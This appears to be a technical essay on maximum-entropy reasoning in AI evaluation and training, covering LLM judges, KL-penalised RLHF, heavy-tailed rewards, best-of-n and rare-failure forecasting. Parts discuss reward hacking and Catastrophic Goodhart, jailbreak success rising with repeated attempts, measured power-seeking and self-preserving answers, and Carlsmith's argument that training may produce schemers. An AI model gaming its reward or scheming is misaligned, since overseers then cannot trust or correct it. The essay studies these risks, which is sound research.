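A judge's probabilities describe how likely it is to output each score, not how often people would give that score. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated from 1 to 5. The relative entropy of the human ratings to the judge's distribution was 4.94 for Qwen2.5 and 2.82 for GPT-4o. Both models were further from the human ratings than a judge that always gave each rating a probability of 0.2, for which the relative entropy could not exceed 2.32, even with logarithms to base 2.

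Chen and colleagues train the judge to minimise this relative entropy, with a small additional loss for missing the most common human label. The method needs several human labels per item, and the observed frequencies are still rough. If 5% of people would give a summary a 1, there is a 77% chance that none of five raters will. To avoid overfitting to this sampling noise, training repeatedly shifts the human frequencies, within a limit, in the direction that most worsens the judge's fit. On SummEval, this step reduced the relative entropy from 0.64 to 0.52.

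*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) trains a small additional component that adjusts the judge's internal state at one layer, and leaves the judge's own weights unchanged. The later layers then turn the adjusted state into new probabilities for the scores. For ordered ratings, the training loss compares cumulative probabilities, as does the distance used earlier to check reconstructions. This method also requires individual ratings for training, but not for the new items it scores.

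Across 14 benchmarks, steering the judge reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance between its distributions and the human ratings from 0.565 to 0.352. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83. The best method that only transformed the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377, so most of the improvement didn't require access to the judge's internal state. Retraining the judge as Chen and colleagues propose gave a closer match but changed about 88 times as many parameters.

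Even a perfect judge wouldn't reach a distance of 0, because a few raters don't represent everyone. If only two people rate a response and each is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5, the true probabilities are on average 0.23 away from the observed ratings. Some of the remaining 0.352 is therefore noise in the human data, and more ratings per item would show how much.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the distributions of six judges instead of correcting one. A small network weights the judges separately for each item, and the combined probability of a score is the weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all scores sum to 1. Training compares only the expected score with a target score, so it needs just one number per item, but the distribution's spread and shape need not match those of human ratings.

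A geometric mean can suppress a warning from one judge. Suppose one judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to a score of 1 and 0.75 to a score of 5, while another assigns only 0.0001 to a 1 and the rest to a 5. With equal weights, an ordinary average would put the probability of a 1 at 0.125, but the geometric mean puts it at about 0.006. Liu and colleagues also sharpen the combined distribution, which reduces the probability to 0.0006. That may be harmless for ranking responses, but it would be dangerous for estimating the chance of harm.

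The designer's choice of the list of outcomes affects a trained judge's results as well as a maximum-entropy reconstruction. Liu and colleagues tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

### Better ranking and better probabilities

Ranking and calibration can improve independently. Multiplying every Bradley-Terry reward by 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises a predicted win rate of 73% to above 99.99%. The table shows how both changed in the work on model judges. Spearman correlation measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.

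| Source | Comparison | Accuracy or ranking | Fit of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o on RewardBench: most likely score, then mean score | 84.0% to 88.0% | Squared error 0.118 to 0.102 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 on SummEval: training on the most common label, then on all labels | 45.8% to 46.6% | Relative entropy 0.74 to 0.52 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 across benchmarks: unmodified, then steered | Spearman correlation 0.449 to 0.579 | Jensen-Shannon distance 0.565 to 0.352 |
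| Liu and colleagues | Six judges: equal weights, then learned weights | Spearman correlation 0.304 to 0.383 | Not a training target |

Steering improved both substantially. Training on all the human labels mainly improved the probabilities. On one of the other datasets, relative entropy dropped from 0.74 to 0.23 while accuracy fell slightly, from 89.2% to 89.0%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have seen little reason to collect several labels per item. In the original ten test settings, the advantage of JudgeMoE's learned weights over the best single judge could have been due to chance. Adding six more settings strengthened the evidence, but some settings share the same examples, so the gain is still uncertain.

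As with reconstructed distributions, a good overall fit can hide a large error in the rare ratings. Suppose 12% of people would give a response a 1, but the judge's probability for that rating is 1.2%, with the other ratings in the right proportions to each other. The relative entropy is about 0.17 with natural logarithms, a third of what remained on SummEval after training on all the labels. If a rating of 1 means $1,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, the expected harm calculated from the judge's probabilities is $12 per response instead of $120, and the team would wrongly reject the $100 safeguard.

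## Maximum entropy in reward learning and policy training

The exponential tilt is used both to infer a reward from people's behaviour and to train a policy, which is a model's rule for choosing what to do or write. Researchers inferring a reward treat the average as evidence about people, and the tilt is a guess that may be wrong. In policy training, the average reward is a target, and the tilt describes the model developers are trying to produce. An error in the reward then changes what the model does, and a few rare responses with extreme rewards can make the method fail entirely.

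### Inferring rewards from average behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from what they do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied it to taxi drivers' routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They described each route by features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed its reward is a weighted sum of these features. The drivers' behaviour doesn't uniquely determine the weights. For instance, if every weight is zero, all routes are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

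One way forward is to require that the model's routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that such a model earns the same average reward as the drivers, whatever the true weights are, because the expected value of a weighted sum depends only on the averages. But many distributions over routes have the right averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy:

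P(route) = exp(θ · features) / Z(θ).

This is an exponential tilt with several known averages instead of one, and the multipliers θ are the reward weights. The algorithm finds them by raising the weight of each feature that the drivers use more than the model predicts, lowering the others, and repeating until the averages match.

Suppose a driver can choose between three routes that take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and their trips average 15 minutes. If time is the only feature, every extra 10 minutes multiplies a route's probability by the same ratio r. An average of 15 minutes requires 3r² + r − 1 = 0, so r is about 0.434, and the weight on time is ln(0.434)/10, or −0.083 per minute.

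Now suppose the 20-minute route goes round a park, and either side of the park takes the same time. If we list the two sides as separate routes, the ratio falls to exactly 1/3:

| List of routes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | Weight per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | −0.083 |
| Four routes, two of them round the park | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.063 | −0.110 |

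The driver now seems about a third more averse to delay, although the trips are the same. The choice of outcomes therefore affects our conclusions about a person's values as well as our predictions of their behavior.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which three routes are equally good. A driver can take route 3 directly, or a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. Some earlier models assigned probabilities at each junction instead, which gives route 3 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, partly because the return trip would have different probabilities. Their objection is persuasive if routes 1 and 2 are really different, but less so if they only pass different sides of a park. The two models differ here only in their starting weights.

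For the taxi drivers, equal weights on routes worked better. The data covered over 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, with 7,403 trips kept for testing. The most probable route under maximum entropy shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the junction model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The average log probability of the drivers' routes was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the junction model, so a typical route was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy. However, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes, and which routes they included may have contributed to the result.

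The method is less reliable when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a route takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, depending on whether a level crossing is open. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation multiplies the chance of each outcome by its exponential weight. With a weight of −0.083 per minute, the model predicts that drivers who take this route will find the crossing open 84% of the time, as if they could influence it. They assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for most roads but not for gambling.

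### Training with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is often the same model before this training. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

expected reward − β × D(π‖π_ref),

where D is relative entropy, also called KL divergence, and the positive number β sets the price of departing from the reference model. If Z is the reference model's average of exp(reward/β), the objective equals β log Z − β D(π‖π*), where

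π*(response) = π_ref(response) × exp(reward/β) / Z.

The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model tilted with λ = 1/β. Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. With β = 1.77, the best policy's rewards average 4 and follow the maximum-entropy distribution from the running example.

Policy training uses the same formula, but the developer chooses the average, usually indirectly through β, rather than estimating unknown ratings. The reference model supplies the starting weights, so the developer doesn't have to list the outcomes or treat them as equally likely. If a response has two wordings, each starts with the probability the reference model gives it.

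It is important that the reward be right. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, points out that the relative probability of two outputs under π* depends on their reward difference divided by β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two outputs, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one a point higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal trained model produces the worse output e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the better one.

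### Extreme rewards at almost no cost

A small relative entropy doesn't guarantee a small change in average reward. Suppose the reference model has an average reward of 0, but with probability 10⁻¹² it writes a response with a reward of one million. A policy could raise the probability of that response to 10⁻⁶ and scale all the others down slightly. The average reward rises by about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1. The relative entropy is only

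10⁻⁶ × ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) × ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁶ × (13.8 − 1) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

In general, if a reward of M has a very small reference probability q, raising the average by 1 requires a probability of about 1/M on that reward. The relative entropy is then about (ln(1/(Mq)) − 1)/M. Whether it shrinks as M grows depends on how fast q falls:

| Reward M | Relative entropy if q = 1/M² | Relative entropy if q = e^(−M) |
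|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000013 | 1.000 |

If there are always larger rewards with probabilities like those in the middle column, a policy can raise the average by 1 with a relative entropy as close to zero as we like. The relative entropy can't be exactly zero, because then the policy, and so the average, would be unchanged. So no distribution minimises the relative entropy, and the tilt doesn't exist because Z is infinite. The KL-penalised objective also has no maximum, however large β is.

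When rewards have thinner tails, raising their average requires a non-negligible change in the distribution. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, tilting the distribution raises the mean to 2 with the smallest possible relative entropy from the original, 0.31.

### What "Catastrophic Goodhart" proves and measures

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any reward level and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above that level and a relative entropy to the reference model below ε. This applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and token probabilities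 can be chosen to produce any distribution over texts.

The danger comes from errors in the reward. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error. If quality is light-tailed but the error makes the score heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous average scores but true quality no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues name this outcome after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

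The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, the reference model writes the million-point response once in 10¹² attempts, so that response would probably never appear in a training run that learns from its own samples. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on the training process.

They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises average quality without limit. For example, suppose both follow normal distributions with mean 0 under the reference model, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for error. After the tilt, average quality is 1/β and average error is 4/β. Quality accounts for only a fifth of the total increase, but it keeps growing as β falls. For the result to hold at every β, the tails must be thinner than exponential. If rewards are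 exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, Z is already infinite at β = 1.

Independence between error and quality is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score has a normal error with variance 4 only when quality is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the score is unbiased, but very high scores come almost entirely from responses in that middle range with large errors. If we keep only responses that score above a rising threshold, their average quality stops improving. Its limit should be 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Either limit shows that an unbiased reward is not enough.

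To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random token sequences had heavy tails.

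Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A policy that gave the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points, at a relative entropy of about 13.35. At the same relative entropy, a policy could draw every response from about the top 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's responses. The search found nothing like the million-point response, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

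Light tails also don't account for the failures researchers have seen. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training too hard against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that quality and error are not independent, and that responses with high errors tend to be worse. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tail failure in principle, but it can introduce a different error. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed level has no reason to avoid larger losses.

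### Stronger penalties and best-of-n

A different penalty can penalize a policy more heavily for making rare responses more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces relative entropy with Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the sum of p²/q over all responses, where p is the policy's probability and q is the reference model's. For the million-point response, p²/q is (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻¹² = 1, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. That is more than 50,000 times the relative entropy for the same change.

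With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives no probability to responses below the threshold. Above the threshold, a response's probability therefore grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not the 1/M² tail in the table.

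Zhang and colleagues tested higher-order Rényi penalties on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed and on attacks that used unusual tokens against the reward model. In both cases, the penalties reduced reward inflation and kept the training reward closer to a stronger "gold" reward than the KL penalty did. They created the heavy tails themselves because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The experiments therefore test how well the penalties work, but don't show how often they are needed.

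Best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. With n = 1,000, the million-point response has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹, so it adds at most 0.001 to the average. Best-of-n can still favour bad responses if the highest scores are misleading. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with evenly distributed scores in which true quality falls once selection is too strong. Limiting the reward to a fixed range therefore doesn't prevent this.

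Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose the strength of selection separately for each prompt. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail from the highest scores, then chooses a weighting of the responses between exponential and linear. They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 responses each. As the number of responses grew, the accuracy of best-of-n typically rose and then fell, even though its scores kept rising. Linear weighting avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than linear weighting without a comparable fall.

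These results don't test Kwa and colleagues' theorem in "Catastrophic Goodhart", which uses "heavy tail" to mean rare scores that can be arbitrarily large. Hsu and colleagues scale the rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near 1.

We also can't predict how well best-of-n will work from the shape of the score distribution. If we replace every score s with e^s, normal scores become heavy-tailed, but best-of-n still chooses the same responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead compares the rank of each score with the response's true quality, and this change of scale doesn't affect the ranks. However, this check requires responses whose quality is known, while the method of Hsu and colleagues needs only the scores.

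### Adding or subtracting uncertainty

So far, each response has had one reward. An ensemble, or a reward model that also predicts a variance, gives a distribution of possible rewards, and the developer must decide what number to use in the tilt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two options, where E averages over the possible rewards r:

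- optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]
- pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², these become μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). The optimistic rule adds to the mean because the exponential gives more weight to unexpectedly high rewards than to equally unexpected low ones. The pessimistic rule corresponds to an adversary who can change the reward distribution but incurs a penalty of β times the relative entropy of the change. The optimal adversary also tilts the distribution exponentially, but towards low rewards.

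Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give responses A and B. A's reward has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5, while B's has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.5. With β = 1, the rule determines which response the trained model prefers:

| Rule | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.125 | 4.625 | B is 1.6 times as likely as A |
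| Mean only | 4.0 | 3.5 | A is 1.6 times as likely as B |
| Pessimistic | 3.875 | 2.375 | A is 4.5 times as likely as B |

Several established ways to combine an ensemble's predictions are special cases of the pessimistic rule. The rule approaches the average prediction when β is very large and the lowest prediction when β is close to zero. When the predictions are normally distributed, it equals the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues propose 1/(2β) as the default multiple, so that developers don't have to tune it. That value depends on using the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, and they acknowledge that the two could differ.

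The normal formula can be much too pessimistic when the ensemble is split. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 5 and two score it 1. The mean is 4.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 0.25, the exact pessimistic reward is 1.40, but the normal formula gives −0.92, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-member ensemble, but they still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles because small ensembles can't reliably estimate finer details. Their paper has no training experiments, so it doesn't show that the default multiple works better than a tuned one.

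### When each sign is justified

If the developer only wants a high expected reward minus the KL penalty, the tilt should use each response's mean reward. Uncertainty around that mean should make no difference, so the developer needs a further reason to add to the mean or subtract from it.

The optimistic rule is correct when the policy can control what causes the spread in scores. Suppose one opening sentence always leads to answers that score 3.5, while another leads to a score of 1 or 5 with equal probability under the reference model. The second opening averages 3, but a trained model can learn to write the better continuation. With β = 1, the optimistic value of this opening is 4.33. The ideal policy favors it over the safer opening and then scores 5 about 98% of the time.

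If the 1s and 5s instead come from raters who disagree about the same answer, the policy can't choose the generous raters. The uncertain answer still earns 3 on average, so preferring it to an answer that earns 3.5 is the same mistake as predicting that drivers will usually find the level crossing open. Optimism about such an answer makes sense only if developers want to explore it, for example because new ratings will improve later training.

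Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is justified if a low reward does more harm than an equally unexpected high reward does good, as with the $1,000 of harm from a rating of 1. It can also protect against errors in the reward model, because training searches for responses with high predicted rewards and tends to find ones that the model overrates. If the predicted means correctly accounted for all the evidence, the chosen responses would not be systematically worse than predicted. The subtraction therefore compensates for means that are too high on unfamiliar responses. It helps only if the estimated uncertainty is also high for those responses, and an ensemble's estimate will be low if all its members make the same mistake.

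### Training for several possible rewards

Reducing each response to one effective reward hides the possibility that people want incompatible things. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) instead keep several complete reward functions. During training, the policy generates n responses, and each reward function counts only the response it scores highest. This encourages the policy to produce at least one good response for every reward function.

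Suppose three quarters of users accept only response A and the rest accept only response B. Training on expected reward produces a policy that always gives A. With n = 2, the best policy under the new objective gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. With n = 4, the shares are 59% and 41%, so the mix depends on n as well as on users' preferences.

The new objective suits a user who sees several responses and picks one. With two responses from the 75/25 policy, the chance that at least one is acceptable is about 81%, compared with 75% for a policy that always gives A. But a user who sees only one response gets an acceptable one 62.5% of the time, instead of 75%. GX-Chen and colleagues say their approach produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That claim holds in their main theorem, where the reward functions are equally likely, but not in this example.

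In a small task with two exactly opposite reward functions, the average reward was zero and ordinary training learned nothing, while the new method learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another test, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each requiring correct answers of a different length. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while the new method covered all four length ranges with the same overall accuracy.

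The test most relevant to uncertain rewards used eight judges per mathematics problem, of whom six, three or one had the correct answer. The new method was more robust than ordinary training and two pessimistic rules, but the test's design put the pessimistic rules at a disadvantage. One rule takes the lowest score, which is zero for every response because no response can match both a correct and an incorrect judge. The other subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. When three of the eight judges are right, it gives the correct answer 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11, which is lower than the zero it gives an answer that no judge accepts.

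## When a trained model produces the outcomes

Researchers have tested versions of three assumptions of equality, and all three can be badly wrong. When people know only a benchmark score, which is an average over tasks, they often assume that every task is about equally hard. When they know only a training loss, which is an average over training examples, they often assume that training is equally likely to find any network with that loss. They may also expect a language model to give every number equally often when they ask for a random one.

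### The tasks behind a success rate

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a benchmark, and we let it try each task 50 times. If a task has a success rate of p and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The share of tasks the model never solves is the average of this quantity over all the tasks, so it depends on how p varies:

| Success rates behind an average of 10% | Tasks unsolved after 50 attempts |
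|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 0.5% |
| Maximum entropy, with even starting weights from 0 to 1 | 16% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 (most rates near 0, a few near 1) | 63% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks and 0% on the rest | 90% |

The first and last rows are the limits. When k is at least 2, the curve (1 − p)^k is convex, so it lies below the straight line between any two of its points. Its average over the tasks is therefore at least its value at the average success rate, which is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The curve is also never above the line from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, so its average can't exceed 1 − 0.1, or 90%. With a single attempt, the curve is that line, so the average success rate determines the answer.

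In this example, the share of tasks solved at least once in two attempts is 0.19 minus the variance of the success rates. If a benchmark reports this share along with the average, readers can calculate the variance.

The spread matters because the model retries the same tasks. If each of the 50 attempts used a new, randomly chosen task, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.5%, no matter how much the tasks differ.

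### Power laws from repeated attempts

Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the average success rate on mathematics and coding problems improves predictably with the number of attempts, k, at each problem. The negative logarithm of this rate falls roughly as a power law, ak^(−b), and is close to the share of problems left unsolved when that share is small. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request. This is surprising because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law.

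*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of success rates across tasks. It reanalyses the results of Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems and of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 on 159 harmful prompts. On each individual problem or prompt, the failure rate did fall exponentially. The average failure rate fell more slowly because a few very hard tasks stayed unsolved for a long time.

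They also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, and this density makes their share of all tasks shrink in proportion to k^(−b).

An average success rate doesn't determine b without a further assumption, such as maximum entropy. With even starting weights, the maximum entropy density is roughly flat near a success rate of zero, so b is 1 for any average strictly between 0 and 1, and doubling the number of attempts eventually halves the unsolved share. The beta distribution in the table has the same average, but its b is 0.1, so the number of attempts has to grow about 1,000-fold to halve the unsolved share. A developer who relied on maximum entropy here could badly underestimate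 how many attempts it would take to solve the remaining tasks.

Llama 3 was an exception, and it supports the explanation. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the spread to make forecasts by fitting a distribution to the number of successes on each task, including tasks with none, and calculating what it implies for more attempts. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the averages. On the real data, the two methods gave similar exponents when they used every sample, but this doesn't show which forecasts better from a small sample.

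A power law can't describe a fixed benchmark indefinitely as the number of attempts grows. If all 128 tasks are solvable, the hardest one eventually accounts for most of the average failure rate, which then falls exponentially again. If some tasks are impossible, for instance because the answer key is wrong, the unsolved share never falls below the share of impossible tasks. Fifty failed attempts aren't enough to tell an impossible task from one with a 0.1% success rate, because a task with that rate also has a 0.95 probability of 50 failures in a row.

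### Forecasting rare failures

Safety testing is often concerned with the opposite tail, where a few requests may be much more likely than the rest to cause a harmful output. Suppose two models each produce a harmful output once in 100,000 requests on average. The first does so with equal probability on every request, while the second always does so on one request in 100,000 and never on the others. For either model, a test with one output for each of 1,000 random requests has a 99% chance of producing no harmful outputs. Over 100,000 new requests, each model has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

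In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values, assuming that minus the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

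For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The method then predicts a highest probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.002, among 10,000 requests and 10^(−1.8), or 0.017, among 100,000.

The main experiment covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is much cheaper than generating many answers. They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to a transformed probability, −log(−log p), using its mean and variance. Maximum entropy gives exactly this normal distribution when the transformed value has even starting weights and a known mean and variance,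 so the comparison also tests a maximum-entropy reconstruction. The errors below are in powers of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Extrapolation from the ten highest | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold, from 1,000 test requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

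An error of 0.76 means the estimate is off by a factor of about 6, and an error of 4.04 means it is off by a factor of about 11,000. The normal distribution also underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation. A normal distribution with the right mean and variance mostly describes the typical requests, which here provide little information about the worst ones.

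The extrapolation still makes large mistakes. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in predicting the highest probability of such an answer was 0.05 for the extrapolation and 0.12 for the normal distribution. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no prompt in the small test made the bad answer more likely than not, and on those the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

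All the deployments were simulated, and they were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, and that assumption may fail when attackers adapt to a model's refusals. A low forecast therefore applies only to the kind of request that was tested.

### Asking a language model for a random number

Language models are poor at giving outcomes equal probability, even when the prompt asks for it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports calling a model 200 separate times for each of several kinds of random choice. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. It answered 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. Five other model families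 also favoured particular answers, though not always the same ones.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T, so the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same. If each number is one token, and 42 has a probability of 0.78 at T = 1 while the other 99 numbers share the rest equally, then the probability of 42 at T = 2 is still 0.16, compared with 0.01 if all 100 numbers were equally likely. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models kept favouring the same few numbers at different temperatures.

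The bias grows when developers train a model to follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after this training, using the full distribution over answers instead of a sample. The distribution became less uniform in all 15 usable pairs. For numbers from 1 to 5, the trained models' most likely answer was 3 in 30 of 33 test conditions. This may be because training usually scores answers one at a time. Such a score doesn't depend on how often the model gives each answer, so it doesn't reward an even spread, and training can amplify a slight preference for one number.

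A model's number sequences can look more random than they are. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), every model came closer to equal frequencies when it wrote a series of numbers in one response. But the models trained to be helpful assistants repeated numbers too rarely, which evens out the frequencies while making each number depend on the earlier ones. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, and its results also differed between numbers generated in one response and numbers generated in separate calls.

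Asking a model for a random string and using it as the source of randomness doesn't avoid the problem. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the characters in such strings were far from uniform for every model it tested. A better method is to have the model describe the distribution and ordinary software draw from it. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), powerful models can produce fairly good random numbers with such tools, or by working through a random-number algorithm step by step. If the code they write fixes the generator's starting value, every run will return the same numbers.

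### Sampling is different from belief

A model that nearly always writes 42 may still state correctly that each number should have a 1% chance. Tests of sampling therefore don't show whether a model follows the principle of indifference when it reasons about something unknown.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) comes closer to testing how models update beliefs. It uses a number game, in which someone sees several examples of a category and decides whether another number belongs to it. If the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64, drawn at random from a category of numbers from 1 to 100, they fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two from 2 upwards". The first category contains 50 numbers and the second only 6, so these four examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as probable under the second. Drawing only powers of two would be a suspicious coincidence if the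 category were all even numbers.

Models became more sensitive to these coincidences when the prompt described the possible categories, and GPT-4o's answers then matched people's almost perfectly. This is evidence that the model can use a list of hypotheses it is given, but not that it would produce a good list by itself. The calculation treats every number in a category as equally likely, which is justified in this game because the examples are drawn at random.

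To test directly how a model reasons from an average, a tester could tell it that ratings from 1 to 5 average 4 and ask for the probability that the next rating is a 1. The tester could compare the answer with the earlier values of 0.048 for maximum entropy and 0.063 for a flat prior with a very large sample. The tester could then check whether the answer changes with the number of raters or when the rating form splits the top score in two.

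### Counting the networks that fit the data

Many networks can have the same training loss, and they may behave very differently on new inputs. A given loss is therefore compatible with a set of networks, just as an average rating is compatible with a set of distributions. Some writers on AI risk try to predict which network training will produce by counting the members of this set.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training might produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The model would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and expect good performance to serve its goals. The strict counting argument is that non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas schemers can have almost any long-term goal, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably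 produce one. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it.

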